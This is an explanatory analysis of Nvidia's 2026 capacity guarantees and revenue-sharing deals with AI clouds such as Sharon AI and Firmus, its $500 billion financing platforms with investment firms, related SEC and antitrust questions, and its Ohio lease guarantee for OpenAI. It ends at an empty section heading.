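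Each extra $1 million a year that Nvidia guarantees adds about $3.7 million to the loan, up to the most the lender will advance against the chips. A cloud short of cash may therefore care more about a high minimum than a low revenue share, because the minimum determines whether it can build at all and it pays the share only if things go well.

The owners get much less protection. In the weak market, they would have about $23 million a year left after running costs and loan payments. Over six years that comes to $138 million, only about $5 million more than the $133 million they invested. In the strong market, they would have about $71 million a year after paying Nvidia its $12 million.

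### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the returns

Nishball and colleagues model the offer for the GB300, the Nvidia chip that Sharon AI is installing. Their terms are illustrative, and they expect most clouds to negotiate a higher floor. The floor in their model starts at $3.68 an hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over the six years, so it must average about $2.10 over the last five. Setting the floor higher at the start suits lenders, who are most concerned about the early payments, and its decline roughly follows the expected fall in rents.

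In their main scenario, the cloud rents chips to customers for a year or less, starting at $6.75 an hour. It keeps the first $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23, and the cloud keeps the other $1.84, for a total of $5.52. If every chip had a customer, first-year rents would have to fall by about 45% to reach the $3.68 floor. If some chips were idle, a smaller fall would bring the cloud's income down to that level.

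The cloud's owners earn an estimated 25.4% a year in this scenario. They would earn up to 40.7% if they charged the same prices without the Nvidia deal. If they had to rent everything to Nvidia, they would earn nothing or lose a little.

The gap of about 15 percentage points is a misleading measure of what the guarantee costs, because the neoclouds this offer is meant for can't borrow enough to earn the 40.7%. A better comparison is with the return such a company could earn on its own, for example by building a smaller data centre with more of its shareholders' money or by borrowing at 10% or more. Nishball and colleagues' results also depend on their forecast of rental prices. A rent of $6.75 an hour reflects the shortage of 2026, and a faster fall in rents than they expect would bring the owners' return closer to zero.

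Their analysis also suggests that a cloud won't accept the offer if it can sign a customer for six years at a fixed price, currently around $4.00 an hour, because it doesn't need the guarantee and has no reason to share its rental revenue. So Nvidia should expect to guarantee mostly clouds with short contracts and less creditworthy customers. It wants to reach those clouds, but it can't assume they will do as well in a downturn as the neoclouds that rent to Microsoft or Meta.

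Nishball and colleagues see the guarantee as temporary. They argue that it gives lenders time to learn how to judge neoclouds with many small customers, until the lenders are willing to lend without Nvidia's help. They compare Nvidia to a central bank, which lends when others won't and steps back when other lenders return. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia profits when the borrowers buy its products, and a crisis that forced it to pay on the guarantee would probably also reduce its income.

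### How the deal appears in the accounts

Nvidia reports the full chip sale upfront. In the invented example, it would report $400 million of revenue and $300 million of gross profit around the time of delivery. Its share of the rent would come later, as customers used the chips.

Under US accounting rules, a company that promises to buy a service generally discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts and doesn't record a debt, because it hasn't yet received the service. Nvidia lists its promises to AI clouds among these future commitments, and the amount falls as other customers or Nvidia's own researchers use the capacity. If the market weakened, Nvidia would record the example's $270 million of payments over six years, long after it had reported the $300 million profit. Its high gross margin in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the guarantees will cost it little.

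The rules also limit what a seller can count as revenue when it pays its own customer. If Nvidia buys capacity from a cloud at a fair price, the payment is an ordinary expense. If it promises to pay more than the capacity is worth, the excess counts as a discount on the chips and reduces revenue. To apply this test, accountants would need to estimate a fair price for GPU rentals years ahead, and no well-established market provides one.

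Nvidia accounts for its guarantees of data-centre leases as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt, and re-estimates their value each quarter. In July it judged the value of its guarantees for AI clouds' leases "not significant", although the most it could have to pay was $3.5 billion. The clouds had put $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, to cover part of any loss.

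In November 2026, newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry was at an early stage and might end without charges, according to *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* in Hürriyet Daily News. The Wall Street Journal couldn't establish the inquiry's precise focus, so it would be premature to connect it with Nvidia's promises to AI clouds.

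A cloud can present Nvidia's guarantee more favorably by counting it as customer spending. Sharon AI included its $4.9 billion agreement with Nvidia in a total contract value of about $8.8 billion, which it defines as estimated committed spending by customers, according to ChannelLife Australia. Nvidia is committed to pay if the chips stand idle, but if the plan succeeds, it will pay little or nothing, and Sharon AI's income will have to come from start-ups and other customers.

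## Sharon AI and Firmus: the first two deals

Nvidia said two Australian companies, Sharon AI and Firmus, were "among the first" to use its offer. Both companies were small compared with their planned purchases. Sharon AI agreed to install up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Australia, and Firmus up to 170,000 chips in Indonesia. Neither planned to have any of the chips running before 2027, so it is too early to tell whether start-ups will rent enough capacity to keep Nvidia from having to pay.

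### Sharon AI's agreement and its size

Sharon AI listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in February 2026, raising $125 million. It leases space in other companies' data centres in Australia and New Zealand, which saves it the cost of building its own and the long wait for a power connection, according to Sean (2026), in *What Does Sharon AI Do?*

Sharon AI's June agreement with Nvidia runs for six years and covers 72 megawatts of new data-centre capacity. Its chief executive, James Manning, said on the company's August 2026 earnings call that the minimum guaranteed by Nvidia was $4.9 billion, an average of $817 million a year.

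The deal is large for Sharon AI, whose revenue was $1.9 million in the quarter when it signed, according to Webull's *SharonAI Shares Rally as Nvidia Deal Overshadows a Messy Earnings Quarter*. Its total assets at the end of 2025 were $133.1 million, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The June announcement does not include a price for the chips. At a rough guess of $50,000 per chip for complete systems, 40,000 chips would cost $2 billion, about 15 times those assets.

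Suppose a bank lent 75% of that, or $1.5 billion, over six years at 7%. The payments would be about $315 million a year, while Sharon AI's revenue was running at less than $8 million a year. A bank would be very unlikely to agree to this on the company's record alone. With the guarantee, the bank can count on $817 million a year from Nvidia once the chips are running. That is about two and a half times the loan payments, before the costs of power, rent and staff. Manning said lenders "can bank the guaranteed revenues in their models".

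Shareholders and other investors have to supply the rest. In June Sharon AI raised $1.6 billion in a private placement, a sale of securities to selected investors. About $900 million of that, or about $69 a share, came from shares and from warrants that convert into shares at almost no further cost. The other $700 million came from notes that pay 4.75% interest and that holders can convert into shares. It had also raised $350 million from convertible notes in April. If the guess of $50,000 per chip is about right, the Nvidia-backed chips would use roughly $500 million of this money, leaving the rest for Sharon AI's other contracts.

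### Who has signed for the capacity

Sharon AI announced in June that it had 132 megawatts of capacity, "of which 102MW is now contracted to end customers". This was misleading because only 60 of the 132 megawatts lay outside the Nvidia agreement, so at least 42 of the 102 must have been capacity that Nvidia had guaranteed but nobody had yet rented. In August it reported 120 megawatts under contract, valued at $8.8 billion including Nvidia's minimum, which shows that it was counting all 72 of Nvidia's megawatts. Other customers had therefore signed for about 30 megawatts by June and 48 by August.

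The table lists the contracts that Manning described on the call. Capital Brief gives the delivery date for ESDS, an Indian cloud company, and Webull reports the first handover to the technology company. The start dates for the last two contracts come from Sharon AI's July announcement and Mitchell (2026), *Sharon AI signs USD $373 million cloud deal in Australia*.

| Customer | Signed in 2026 | Value | Delivery or first revenue |
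|---|---|---|---|
| Canva, GMI and ESDS | First quarter | About $1.3 billion | ESDS required delivery by 16 September 2026 |
| Unnamed technology company | May | $950 million | Customer accepted the first cluster in August 2026 |
| Nvidia | June | At least $4.9 billion | Installation planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Unnamed AI lab | July | $1.32 billion | Revenue expected from the first half of 2027 |
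| Unnamed AI platform | August | $373 million | Revenue expected from the first quarter of 2027 |

Sharon AI's large contracts, other than Nvidia's, are five-year take-or-pay agreements. The company could sign customers like these without Nvidia's help, although some had to put up security first. ESDS, for example, had to provide $140 million in letters of credit or bank guarantees.

### Finding tenants for the Nvidia-backed chips

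Manning expected to rent most of the Nvidia-backed chips to companies that build AI models or run them for users. He said most would sign take-or-pay contracts for three to five years, leaving a small portion of the chips for short-term rental. But Nishball and colleagues found that companies running models for users were unwilling to commit for more than a year. Manning was selling the capacity, so he had reason to sound confident, but the shortage of chips in 2026 may also have persuaded start-ups to accept longer terms. If he is right, Nvidia's promise will matter mostly in the last years of the agreement, or if a tenant goes bankrupt.

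Prices in August left both companies a wide margin above the minimum. Sharon AI's contract with the AI platform paid more than $4 per GPU per hour, and Manning pointed to it when an analyst asked what the Nvidia-backed chips might earn. The average minimum is about $2.33, so rents could fall roughly 40% before reaching it. If Sharon AI rented every chip at $4 all year, it would earn about $585 million above the minimum, to be split with Nvidia. But the chips won't all be running until mid-2027, and the price could be quite different by then.

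Sharon AI had just leased another 80 megawatts, bringing its total to 212. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, asked whether the company would first sell the chips that Nvidia backs or the 92 megawatts that nobody had signed for. The order matters because Nvidia pays if the chips it backs stand idle, but nobody pays if the other capacity does. Manning answered that the company was concentrating on the Nvidia-backed chips because it had already settled their design and delivery dates and could promise them to customers.

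That also makes financial sense while rents are far above the minimum, but it might not in a slump. If a customer offered $2 an hour, Sharon AI would do better to put that customer on its own unsold machines and collect the minimum from Nvidia for the idle ones. The contract may forbid this, but the companies haven't published terms that show whether it does.

### What Sharon AI had running by November

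By November Sharon AI's contracts were worth about $9.6 billion, according to Sean, but in the quarter to September its revenue was only $9.9 million and it lost $43.8 million. Its contracted capacity had risen by nine megawatts since August, to 129. The increase must have come from other customers, because the company had already counted Nvidia's share in full. It still valued the Nvidia agreement at the minimum price.

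Sharon AI told investors that power was on at all 12 sites where it had customers. It was waiting for the customers to test the machines, because they pay nothing until they accept a cluster. The company expected 30 of the 129 megawatts to earn money from January 2027, which would raise its annualized revenue from $50 million to between $400 million and $450 million. Most of the increase depends on two clusters passing their tests in December and January.

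Even if Sharon AI meets that target, we will learn little about the Nvidia deal. The contracts the company signed before June average about $450 million a year over five years, enough to account for the whole target. The Nvidia-backed chips come later. In August, Manning planned to install them in the first half of 2027 and to be charging for all of them by the third quarter.

Delays are expensive because Sharon AI has to finish paying for hardware on delivery. Customers had promised about $0.8 billion in deposits, but this money typically stays in escrow until they accept the machines, so Sharon AI needs its own cash or borrowed money to cover the gap. At the end of September it had $1.39 billion in unfinished installations, compared with $89 million of technology equipment in service.

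Manning said in August that lenders had completed their technical checks and that loan talks were "very advanced", but he announced no facility and gave no interest rate. Stock investors had committed sooner. The stock reached $28.12 on the day Sharon AI announced the ESDS contract, well under half the price of about $69 in the June placement. It rose almost 16% in one day in August, according to Webull, even though the company had just reported a quarterly loss of $430.4 million. Much of that loss was probably on paper, because convertible notes become a larger liability when the share price rises. Sharon AI had recorded a $70.2 million adjustment to the value of its notes in the first quarter.

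### Firmus and the Batam campus

Firmus used to mine Bitcoin. Investors had valued it at $5.5 billion by the time it announced its deal in late June, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*. It plans to operate a 360-megawatt campus on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. The campus, which the Singapore-based data-centre company DayOne is building, would use five times as much power as Sharon AI's Nvidia-backed site.

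The agreement with Nvidia runs until 2034 and covers up to 170,000 chips, including some from Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300. Firmus plans to install them through 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's promise typically lasts six years from installation, which would cover the last chips until 2034 and may explain the end date. Quartz (2026) reported that Firmus expects the campus to open in the first quarter of 2027. Only part of it is likely to be working then, because the chips will arrive over two years.

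Firmus had already won business without this kind of support. In March it signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply an unnamed technology company with about 18,400 GB300s in Melbourne, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). Its Australian projects mainly serve hyperscalers, whereas Batam is meant for many smaller AI companies, BTW Media reported. Firmus found a large customer for one site but still wanted Nvidia's credit for another, which supports Nvidia's claim that the financing problem comes from the tenants.

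The Batam order is also large relative to Firmus's size. At the same rough $50,000 per chip, 170,000 chips would cost $8.5 billion, over one and a half times investors' valuation of the company. The cost is probably higher, since newer chips tend to be more expensive. A lender advancing 75% would have $6.4 billion at stake. A high valuation would give the lender little protection if the campus stood empty, because the valuation depends on projects like this one.

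Firmus wrote that "based on customer commitments" it expects $25 billion to $30 billion from "committed offtake agreements" in the first six years. On a plain reading, this means AI companies have already promised to rent that much capacity. But the announcement doesn't name any customers or lenders, or give the size of Nvidia's guarantee.

Firmus may be counting Nvidia's guarantee as a customer commitment, as Sharon AI does. Nvidia's promises to AI clouds totalled $36 billion on 26 July, about four weeks after the Firmus announcement. Subtracting Sharon AI's $4.9 billion leaves about $31 billion, just enough to include Firmus's $25 billion to $30 billion. This could be a coincidence, since other clouds may account for some of the total. But if start-ups with weak credit had committed $25 billion to a campus that wasn't yet open, Firmus would probably have named at least a few of them.

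If the guess is right, Firmus accounted for more than two-thirds of what Nvidia had promised under such agreements by late July. Nvidia's programme for supporting many small clouds would then depend mostly on one campus in Indonesia and on how well one company fills it. That would also leave at most about $6 billion for a third large partner by that date.

Nvidia's shares in Firmus add only slightly to the risk. A 10% stake, for example, would be worth $550 million at the June valuation. Nvidia could lose that only once, while a guarantee of $25 billion over six years would cost it more than $4 billion a year if nobody rented the chips.

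Sharon AI hopes to do more business on these terms. Manning told investors that Nvidia might expand the arrangement if the first 40,000 chips went well. Any expansion would also depend on whether Nvidia resumes the deals it has reportedly paused.

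## What became of the offer: outside lenders and paused deals

On 10 August 2026, less than six weeks after introducing the revenue-sharing offer, Nvidia announced a plan for outside investors to pay for far more of its customers' chips. It had signed memorandums of understanding with the financial firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to create financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion. On 27 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of its revenue-sharing deals with AI clouds. Nvidia replied that the offer was still in place.

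### The $500 billion platforms

The $500 billion is a target. A memorandum of understanding states what the parties intend to do and usually doesn't oblige anyone to lend. The partnerships are "subject to execution of the final agreements", according to the joint press release. Nvidia said the platforms should raise the money from third parties "over time" and gave no end date. For comparison, Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026) puts the expected spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at roughly $800 billion in 2026 alone.

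Roytburg (2026) explains in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* how a platform could work. An independent company, or financing vehicle, raises money and buys Nvidia's chips and other data-centre equipment. An AI company leases the equipment or commits to using it, and the vehicle borrows against those payments. Firms such as Apollo and KKR arrange the debt and sell it to the institutions whose money they manage, mostly insurers and pension funds. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that the AI company doesn't need a large sum upfront because it leases the chips instead of buying them.

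Nvidia has a reason to look beyond the bond market, as Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related borrowing already makes up nearly a quarter of new investment-grade debt in the United States, Roytburg reports. Insurers and pension funds have a lot of money to invest for the long term, because they owe annuities and pensions decades from now. Long-term investment suits a data-centre building better than the chips inside it, which may need replacing after five or six years.

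Some of this "third-party" money may come from insurers in the same group as the firm arranging the deal, which could buy the debt through them. Apollo owns the retirement insurer Athene, and KKR owns the insurer Global Atlantic. Both groups are independent of Nvidia.

### How residual-value support differs from a take-or-pay promise

Nvidia said it might in some cases provide residual-value support, a guarantee of what the equipment will later be worth, for up to 25% of a project. It hasn't explained exactly what the 25% refers to. The example below assumes it means a quarter of the purchase price.

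The invented data centre used earlier to explain the July offer has $500 million of systems. In this example, a financing vehicle buys the systems and leases them to an AI company for five years. If the investors want a 7% annual return and assume the systems will be worthless at the end, they need about $122 million a year in rent. If Nvidia promises that the systems will be worth at least $125 million after five years, the investors need only about $100 million a year, because they can count on getting that $125 million back.

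Nvidia's promise has cut the AI company's rent by 18%. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls the support "in a certain sense, a price cut", according to Roytburg. Unlike an ordinary discount, though, the support costs Nvidia money only if the old chips turn out to be worth less than it promised.

| | July offer | August platforms, with Nvidia's support |
|---|---|---|
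| Who buys the chips | The AI cloud, mostly with borrowed money | A financing vehicle, which leases them to an AI company |
| When Nvidia pays | In any year when the cloud can't rent out enough capacity | At an agreed date, if the equipment is worth less than promised |
| Most that Nvidia could pay in the example | $900 million over six years | $125 million |
| What Nvidia gets besides the price of the chips | A share of rent above the minimum, and the use of capacity it pays for | Nothing that it has announced |

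If Nvidia provided residual-value support and the systems were worthless after five years, it would still be $175 million ahead because of its $300 million gross profit on the chips.

The investors take on more risk. Suppose the AI company goes bankrupt after two years, and the vehicle can find a new tenant only at half the rent. The investors would receive $50 million less a year for three years, or $150 million less in total. Nvidia would owe them nothing for that shortfall unless the contract also covered a tenant's default. If the systems were worth $40 million at the end, Nvidia would pay $85 million.

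So the investors will care a great deal about who the tenant is. Nvidia says the platforms are for "qualified" AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds. Small clouds whose customers sign one-year contracts most needed the July offer, but they may find it as hard to qualify with Apollo or KKR as with a bank.

Nvidia is well placed to judge what its chips will be worth, since it knows before anyone else when their successors will arrive and how much better they will be. It also affects that value, because the faster it improves its chips, the less the old ones are likely to be worth and the more it may have to pay.

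Small promises on individual projects could still add up to a large sum. If Nvidia supported a quarter of the full $500 billion, it could owe up to $125 billion, more than three times what it had promised to AI clouds under capacity agreements by July. The actual figure should be lower, because Nvidia plans to support only some projects.

### Does outside money end the circularity?

In its post about the platforms, Nvidia asked "Is this circular financing?" and answered that the initiative "is designed to address that concern". It argues that the financial firms will examine each project's customer, demand and expected income themselves and decide independently whether to invest.

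Wall Street analysts disagreed about whether the plan eased worries about circular financing. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought it did, because third parties would supply most of the capital. Analysts at UBS Global Wealth Management wrote that the plan "raises further questions about AI circular financing", according to Axios.

Moore is right about the amounts. In the example, Nvidia receives $400 million for its chips and could have to give back at most $125 million, or 31 cents on the dollar. Outside investors also have a reason to turn down a data centre that nobody needs, while a supplier might be tempted to support it to make the sale. If outside investors put up most of the money without Nvidia's support, that would be good evidence of real demand.

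But lenders' judgement is less independent in the projects that Nvidia supports. The value of a five-year-old GPU is one of the hardest things for a lender to estimate, and Nvidia's support would make lenders less dependent on that estimate. Vivek Arya of Bank of America argued that Nvidia's chips are unusually easy to finance because they can move from one operator to another and Nvidia's software extends their useful lives. But investors' need for the support suggests that they aren't fully convinced of this.

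Nvidia's money could also come back to it through the tenant. The platforms are meant partly for leading AI labs, and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI. If a lab sold shares to Nvidia and used the proceeds to rent Nvidia chips, the money would still return to Nvidia, even with a financing vehicle in between. To rule this out, we would need to know who the tenants are and where they get their money, but Nvidia hasn't named any tenants.

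The other complaint about circular financing is that everyone could lose money at once. With outside capital, Nvidia would lose less in a crash, and insurers and pension funds would lose more. Thompson is concerned because these institutions look for safe investments, unlike the technology companies that paid for the early boom from their own profits. Spreading the losses widely could make them easier to bear if no single insurer holds too much of the debt.

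Nvidia may instead have wanted the platforms to help it compete with other chipmakers. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, thinks it sees them as "another competitive moat", because cheaper financing gives customers a reason to choose its chips. Shares in Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon, which all compete with Nvidia in AI chips, fell after the announcement, while Nvidia's barely moved. That fits his view but is weak evidence for it, since share prices move for many reasons.

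### The SEC guidance on data-centre debt

Companies that own data centres can raise this kind of money through securitisation, selling bonds and repaying them from the data centres' income. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) predicted that much of the $500 billion would come from securitising GPUs, but Seth Messner, a partner at the law firm Katten, told CNBC that it wasn't yet clear whether the platforms would use securitisation or other kinds of credit.

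Twelve days before Nvidia's announcement, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had made data-centre securitisations simpler. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators acting under the Dodd-Frank Act required firms that package loans into asset-backed securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. Sharing the losses gives these firms less reason to package bad loans.

The rule covers only securities backed by "self-liquidating" financial assets, which turn into cash within a limited time under their own terms. A mortgage qualifies because nothing is left of it once the borrower has repaid. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote to the SEC staff on 23 July arguing that a data centre doesn't qualify, because the building remains after the bondholders have been repaid and may even have gained value. The firm added that the bondholders' income depends on how well someone runs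 the data centre, finds customers and controls costs.

The staff agreed on 29 July that these bonds don't fall under the rules. Strictly speaking, that isn't an exemption, though Reuters' *US SEC exempts certain data center bonds from key securitization rules* calls it one. Dechert, another law firm, found the speed of the reply more striking than its content, since lawyers had applied the same reasoning for years to bonds backed by rental homes, fibre networks and other property.

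Sellers of such bonds can therefore ignore the 5% requirement. They are also exempt from some disclosure duties and from a rule against certain conflicts of interest, such as betting against bonds they helped to sell. The immediate effect is probably small, because sponsors typically keep 30% or more of the risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026). Some existing contracts require the sponsor to keep all of the equity, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS* (2026). But investors who want sponsors to keep a stake now have to negotiate for it, and Stan's *Data centre securitisation* (2026) reports that lawyers expect sponsors to be able to hold less.

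It is doubtful whether the guidance covers chips. Latham's description of a data centre includes buildings, power, cooling, networks and security systems, but doesn't mention GPUs. Latham's main argument is that the asset outlasts the debt, which is true of a building but much less certain for a GPU bought with a five-year loan. Messner thought a plan to securitise Nvidia's computing equipment "sounds very similar to what Latham was describing". But Hogan Lovells Cadwalader stresses that the staff's view has no legal force and that different facts could lead to a different answer.

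Dechert expects bonds to be more likely to count as asset-backed securities if they are repaid mainly from long leases and a manager has little to do. A vehicle that leased all its chips to one AI lab for five years would largely fit that description. One that rented chips to dozens of start-ups by the month would look more like an ordinary business and would be more likely to escape the 5% rule. The rule could therefore apply to the deals with the steadiest income and not to the riskier ones.

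### The reported pause

The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 August, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had stepped back from the July offer the week before and put some deals on hold, according to a Reuters summary published the same day. Nvidia might still revise the programme or fold it into another one. Reuters' summary doesn't identify the other programme, so we can't assume it was the platforms announced on 10 August.

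The Journal gave two reasons. Some Nvidia employees had told current and potential customers that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny, and that how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business practices was a sensitive issue. Some potential partners also disliked how much control Nvidia wanted. It had told some of them that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, and had signalled that it preferred several smaller AI companies to one large customer.

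Nvidia had understandable reasons for both conditions. It has to pay if the capacity stands idle, so it wants to know who the tenants are, as a bank would. A single large tenant can empty the data centre by leaving, while ten small ones are unlikely to leave in the same month unless demand falls across the market. Without some limit, a cloud could also borrow on Nvidia's credit and then rent everything to a company like Microsoft, in which case Nvidia would have taken a risk to reach a customer it already had.

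These conditions can be costly for a cloud. Signing one contract for 10,000 chips costs less than signing 50 contracts for 200 each, and a large customer is more likely to sign for several years. A cloud can also lose a tenant if Nvidia has to approve its customers. If Nvidia rejects a company offering $3 an hour and the next best offer is $2.50, the cloud loses most of the difference, because Nvidia would have received less than half of it under the terms analysts have modelled. Clouds with no other way to borrow are the most willing to accept these conditions.

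Nvidia's spokesperson said the business model introduced in July "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The Journal hadn't claimed that Nvidia had abandoned the programme, and the statement doesn't address individual deals, so Nvidia could have said the same thing after pausing several of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treats the statement as a denial, though it later partly acknowledges that the statement is compatible with paused deals.

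If the Journal is right, Nvidia began holding back deals only days before its August earnings call, on which Kress told investors that the model could bring in billions of dollars. Her statement could still be accurate, because the revenue could come from contracts Nvidia had already signed. But investors would have wanted to know that the company was reconsidering new ones.

The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) notes that the reports didn't identify the paused deals, and that neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether its own was among them. It also points out that a pause mainly hurts the clouds with the fewest other ways to buy chips, while hyperscalers can keep buying as before.

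### The antitrust question

US law allows a company to be dominant. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than by having a better product. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a seller of goods may not make a sale, lease or discount conditional on the buyer avoiding a competitor's goods if this may substantially lessen competition.

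The approval rule resembles a limit on resale. In a 1967 case about Schwinn bicycles, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer couldn't control to whom its distributors resold bicycles they had bought. It overruled that decision ten years later, and courts now weigh the harm such limits do to competition against their benefits.

A court would probably accept that Nvidia has a legitimate interest in the tenants whose rent it guarantees. The preference for small AI companies might even increase competition among them. But the clouds own these chips, and Nvidia would help decide which AI companies get computing power while it is scarce. Nvidia owns shares in some AI companies and could favour them, or it could pass over companies that also use rival chips. None of the reports accuses it of either, but an approval rule would make both possible.

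Exclusivity is a separate issue, which courts judge by how much of the market a deal closes to competitors, and for how long. The reports on the July offer don't mention a ban on rival chips, but another Nvidia deal comes close to one. According to Jon Peddie Research, the Ohio campus whose leases Nvidia guarantees for OpenAI will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. One campus is a small part of the market. The legal risk would be greater if Nvidia attached the same condition to a large share of its guarantees, because that would shut AMD and other rivals out of many data centres for years.

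Generous credit is not illegal in itself. In a case that reached the Supreme Court twice, US Steel lent money on easy terms to a Kentucky property developer who agreed to put up its prefabricated houses. The court ruled for US Steel in 1977, reasoning that a lender's willingness to take more risk than others doesn't show that it has power over the credit market. Nvidia could make the same argument about its guarantees and add that AMD offers similar ones. But Nvidia is the dominant seller of AI chips, which US Steel never was in houses, so a court would look harder at any conditions attached to Nvidia's help.

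According to The Next Web, no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme as of 28 August, and none of the reporting suggested that one was imminent. This is only mildly reassuring for Nvidia, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, often investigate for months before the public hears of it. Competitors and customers can also sue. The SEC inquiry that newspapers reported in November concerns Nvidia's accounting, and the SEC doesn't enforce antitrust law.

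### The platforms and the offer in December 2026

None of the six financial firms appears to have announced a final agreement with Nvidia by early December. A platform could be close to its first deal or still under negotiation. The $500 billion remains a target.

The SEC staff's guidance still seems to be in effect. CFi.CN's *AI数据中心债监管意外松绑 401k投资风险悄然上升* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 3 December, describes it as current and puts the market for data-centre securitisations at more than $60 billion. The platforms' target is about eight times that, so unless the market grows very quickly, they will also need to borrow in other ways.

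There is less news about the revenue-sharing offer. In late October, EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* still described such agreements in the present tense, but that would be accurate even if Nvidia had stopped signing new ones. Sharon AI's accounts are better evidence, because in November the company still counted Nvidia's guaranteed minimum among its contracts and so evidently considered its own deal in force. Deals that Nvidia paused before signing wouldn't appear in any cloud's accounts, so the Journal could be right about those deals and Nvidia could also be right that the model is still in place.

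## OpenAI: from a $100 billion investment plan to a $105 billion guarantee

On 17 August 2026, a week after announcing the financing platforms, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion to support a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will rent. Eleven months earlier, Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying cash for shares as the company expanded. Nvidia will have to pay under the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults.

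### The 2025 investment plan

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as the capacity came online, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's later estimates for Ohio imply that it sells $35 billion to $47 billion of hardware per gigawatt, so its investment would have covered about a quarter of OpenAI's hardware bill.

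Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). On 2 December 2025, Kress told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." She said Nvidia's forecast of roughly $500 billion in chip demand for 2025 and 2026 didn't include the deal. OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, though Kress said it wanted to buy directly.

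At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that talks over Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026).

Nvidia invested far less than $100 billion in OpenAI. Its accounts combine the stake with other holdings, so they give only a rough upper limit. Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's publicised investments in all the leading AI labs at nearly $50 billion. Nvidia had planned to put $10 billion of that into Anthropic, which would leave at most about $40 billion for OpenAI. The cash it had paid OpenAI by July was probably lower. In the six months to 26 July, Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its stakes in all private companies, and it expected to pay for another $18 billion of promised investments by January 2027.

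### What Nvidia guaranteed in Ohio

SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County. The first part consists of nine data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026), and OpenAI is already a shareholder.

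OpenAI has the same credit problem as a neocloud, but over a much longer period. SB Energy has to raise money for buildings that take decades to pay off, and its tenant, OpenAI, has no investment-grade rating. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that the leading AI labs are growing faster than their credit can support. According to the guarantee contract, SB Energy's affiliate agreed to lease the site to OpenAI "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee.

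In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, describes this exclusivity as what Nvidia received for its credit support.

| | September 2025 plan | August 2026 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Letter of intent; talks reportedly stalled in January 2026 | Signed |
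| Capacity | At least 10 gigawatts | 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on about 3.8 more |
| Nvidia's outlay if OpenAI pays its bills | Up to $100 billion | Nothing |
| Nvidia's loss if OpenAI fails | Whatever it has invested by then | Up to $105 billion, less anything it recovers |
| What Nvidia gets besides chip sales | Shares in OpenAI | Near-exclusive use of the site for its hardware |

None of the guarantee is in effect yet. Each part generally starts when SB Energy has finished a data centre and OpenAI's lease on it begins. Nvidia expects the first data centre to open in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, and the rest by 2030. Its exposure on each lease then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. OpenAI will already have paid some of the rent on the early leases when the last ones start, so Nvidia may never be liable for the full $105 billion at once.

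Nvidia's guarantee also ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating or supplies a guarantee from a sufficiently strong bank. Nvidia hasn't published the rating OpenAI would need.

Most of the campus still needs new power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, less than a fifth of the 4.25 gigawatts, to run largely on existing grid equipment. Delays would postpone Nvidia's liability, but also its chip sales.

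### Who gets paid if OpenAI defaults

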